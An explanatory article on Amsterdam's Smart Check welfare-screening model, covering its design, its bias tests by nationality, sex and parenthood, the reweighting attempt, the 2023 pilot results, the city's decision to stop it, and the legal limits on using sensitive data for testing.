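Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find more of the applications with real problems. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

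The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict the label "investigation-worthy". The label covers serious mistakes as well as fraud, and the city admitted that its staff could interpret it in different ways. The records included only people officials had already chosen to investigate. More than half of them had the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

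The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) lists income as another possible proxy. Smart Check still used income, which is hard to avoid when checking whether people are poor enough to qualify. Financial records can also be out of date. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) gives the example of an applicant who used to have too much money to qualify but no longer does. An algorithm will misjudge that person if the city has not updated the file.

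The model was an explainable boosting machine, a machine-learning model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up. Staff could therefore see, for example, how much the number of addresses had raised somebody's score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, one employee then checked whether the case needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit.

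### The first bias tests

The team ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications to find out which flags were wrong, without consequences for the applicants.

The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than people without Dutch nationality.

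Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure. Lighthouse published these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

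Dutch applicants did worse on the second line, and non-Dutch applicants did worse on the others. When base rates differ, no correction can remove all of these gaps at once.

The city chose the third measure, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. A needless investigation can be frightening, and officials wanted every group to share that burden equally. They rejected the second measure because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than the harm to vulnerable groups.

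This is a reasonable choice, but it is easy to confuse with giving innocent people in both groups the same chance of being flagged. The table implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the sample and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7% to match the Dutch one, about 34% of innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have been flagged, compared with 26% of innocent Dutch applicants. This is because only 40% of the non-Dutch group were innocent. The share of a whole group that is wrongly flagged is close to the share of its innocent members who are flagged only when almost everyone in the group is innocent.

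Rates of 60% and 47% are also far too high for ordinary applicants, so the table probably covers people caseworkers had already picked out. That may help explain why the model and the caseworkers had opposite biases. If caseworkers referred non-Dutch applicants only on stronger evidence, a larger share of those referrals would be justified. A model trained on the results would then assign higher risk to traits common among non-Dutch applicants. This explanation fits the figures, but no published test confirms it.

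### Reweighting the training data

The team tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

An invented example with 1,000 past cases shows the effect. The weight for each combination of group and label is the number of cases it would have if the label were equally common in both groups, divided by the number it actually has. This formula is common, but the city may have used different weights.

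| | Actual cases | Cases if the groups had equal rates | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worthy | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

Now suppose that 300 of the non-Western applicants and 100 of the Western ones have moved house recently, and that within each group, movers are no more likely than others to be labelled investigation-worthy. The label then applies to 60% of the non-Western movers and 40% of the Western ones, which is 220 of the 400 movers, or 55%. The rate among everyone else is about 47%. A model that isn't given nationality will therefore still score movers as riskier, although moving only indicates which group a person probably belongs to.

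With the weights, the 180 investigation-worthy non-Western movers count as 150, as do the other 120 non-Western movers. The Western movers count as 50 investigation-worthy and 50 not. The rate among movers is then 50%, the same as for everyone else, so house moves no longer help the model predict who is worth investigating. If moving did predict errors within each group, the weights would preserve most of that predictive value.

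The method needs nationality during training but not when the model scores a new applicant. It also doesn't identify the cause of the original gap. The weights correct the error if officials had labelled non-Western applicants too harshly, but if those applicants did make more mistakes, for instance because the forms were in their second language, the weights make the model underestimate how often they make them.

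In the city's next tests, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown, and the team had tried to correct only the nationality bias. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and they fared even worse after the correction. The city told the journalists that it had not included whether applicants had children in its own bias analysis.

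Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, warned in a letter that equal results for migrants overall could hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular postcodes. The finding about parents is a slightly different case. It shows how correcting for one trait can harm people who share another trait that nobody is measuring.

### The live pilot

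The pilot ran between spring and late summer 2023, though sources differ on the exact months. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

Published accounts also differ on the design. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse's account of its method says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register entry may explain both descriptions. Enforcement staff checked every application the model flagged, and benefits staff could still refer the others, but apparently nobody made a separate selection without the model. If so, any comparison with caseworkers relies on figures from an earlier period.

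The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, when it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. The bias also returned in a different form:

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
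| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, saying that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's results, because if investigations increase and the success rate hardly changes, needless investigations must increase too. Lighthouse's version is more convincing because it published the figures it used, while the project page has none. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still says that the model can judge applications better than a staff member.

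### Why the correction did not hold

Lighthouse thinks the model flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low. It traces the low threshold to the training data, where cases worth investigating were much more common than among ordinary applicants.

If half of the training cases merited investigation but only 7% of live applications did (the share caseworkers used to flag), an applicant who just reached the threshold of 0.56 had about a 9% chance of needing investigation. In the training data, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. The starting odds drop from 1 in the training data to 7/93, or about 0.075, among live applications. The odds at the threshold drop in proportion to about 0.096, which is a probability of 9%.

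The threshold therefore weighted the harms very differently from how its designers could have intended. A threshold at a true probability of 56% implies that a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed case, while one at 9% implies that a missed case is about ten times worse. Raising the threshold to a score of roughly 0.94 would have restored the original balance.

This does not explain why the bias changed direction. If anything, the rarity of real problems should have widened the gap against non-Dutch applicants. If the city had balanced the false positive shares on the sample in the earlier table, the model would have flagged 34% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 26% of innocent Dutch ones. Among ordinary applicants, nearly all of whom are innocent, non-Dutch people would again have had the larger share of wrong flags, but in the pilot Dutch people did.

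Some of the reversal may be due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is a gap of about 22%, but a model equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The real counts may have been higher, which would make chance a less likely explanation. Chance is also a less likely explanation for the nationality gap, which Lighthouse describes as substantial.

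Another possibility is that the staff who checked the flags were biased. A flag counted as wrong when an official decided that the application had not needed investigating. Suppose the model flags 100 applicants from each group, and 40 in each group have done nothing wrong. If officials clear all 40 of the Dutch applicants but only 30 of the others, the records will show more wrong flags for the Dutch, and the model will seem biased against them. The city could have tested this by having two officials judge the same files with names and nationalities removed. An audit that uses past refusals as its baseline, like the one of the Dutch visa model, has a similar weakness.

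The applicants may also have changed. The first test covered a year of the pandemic, and people who lost work during a lockdown may have had different finances from those who applied in the summer of 2023. These explanations are all conjecture. The data show only that the correction balanced the two groups in one set of applications but not in the next.

### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop Smart Check. The city had required the model to avoid unintended discrimination and could not be certain that the model did. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The council backed Groot Wassink in April 2024.

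Another year of the pilot would probably not have established for certain whether the model was biased. If a model wrongly flags 10% of one group and 11% of another, a standard test needs about 15,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At the pilot's pace, collecting that many applications would have taken more than four years. A larger bias would have shown up sooner, but no feasible pilot could have proved that the model was unbiased.

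Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about Smart Check in the autumn of 2021 and advised the city to abandon the experiment in March 2022. It objected to the lack of democratic control and to the use of year of birth as a risk factor, which the designers then removed. It also argued that running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

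The designers could answer the first objection by deleting an input, but the last applies to any version of the model, even a perfectly unbiased one. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had approved the project. Council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

Better safeguards would not have removed all of the clients' distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' attitudes to AI in welfare decisions and uses Smart Check as an example. In the study, a hypothetical right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

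There is a good case that the experiment worked. The city set conditions in advance, tested the model on real applications, found that it failed and withdrew it after a few months. The city spent about €500,000 of its own money and paid Deloitte €35,000, far less than the childcare benefits scandal cost. Without the live test, officials would have relied on earlier results that looked fair.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it also had consequences. The city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The caseworkers did not have to prove that they did not discriminate. In October 2023, a few weeks before Groot Wassink announced his decision, the city executive had rejected a ban on algorithms and agreed with its auditors that bias is at least as hard to detect in people as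 in algorithms (City of Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023).

The city has promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times. In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted for the council in 2024, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks alongside those based on suspicion. The pilot is a better test than the earlier ones because it also covers people not under suspicion. It would produce better training data too, but Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says the city will not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

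Others still disagree about whether governments should use risk profiling. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), advice from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, would allow profiling of people already on welfare under strict conditions, combined with random samples to prevent feedback loops. Amnesty International wants a complete ban on risk profiling by governments. In June 2026 it called on them to stop using such systems without waiting for a ban (van Trigt, 2026, in *Amnesty International*).

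### The data needed for testing

The designers had kept nationality, sex and age out of the model, so the testers had to link each applicant's result to those details to compare how often each group was wrongly flagged.

European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists the individual records, so Lighthouse designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, returning only totals. The tests covered eight groupings by sex, age, nationality and parenthood, for the training data, the first test and the pilot, before and after reweighting. Other agencies could copy this arrangement, though it requires some trust in the agency's figures. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, and some figures for the reweighted model differ from those in its bias report. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

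The city's register entry does not state the legal basis for using these traits in tests, although it links to a data protection assessment. A text published by Leiden University explains that government bodies must be able to trace any use of personal data to a legal duty or a public task. Amsterdam has a public task of providing social assistance and could argue that this includes checking its methods for discrimination.

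That argument is stronger for some traits than for others. Sex, age and nationality are ordinary personal data under EU law, while ethnic origin and religion have extra protection. Dividing nationalities into Western and non-Western comes close to recording ethnic origin, and the Dutch foreign ministry's data protection officer had already objected to the use of nationality in visa profiling for a similar reason. The AI Act permits the use of sensitive data in bias tests, but the city could not rely on it because the EU passed the Act in 2024, after the pilot had ended.

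Nationality is also a poor substitute for ethnicity. These tests count a woman of Turkish descent who was born in Amsterdam and has only a Dutch passport as Dutch and Western, so they could miss discrimination against her entirely. The city says it does not ask welfare applicants about their religion or origin, so that this information cannot influence decisions. That may protect her from a prejudiced caseworker, but it also makes discrimination against people like her harder to detect.

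Surnames can fill part of the gap. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that an internal analysis at the UWV, the national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. Such a comparison could include the woman from Amsterdam if she has a Turkish name, but would miss many people of Surinamese descent, whose surnames are often Dutch.
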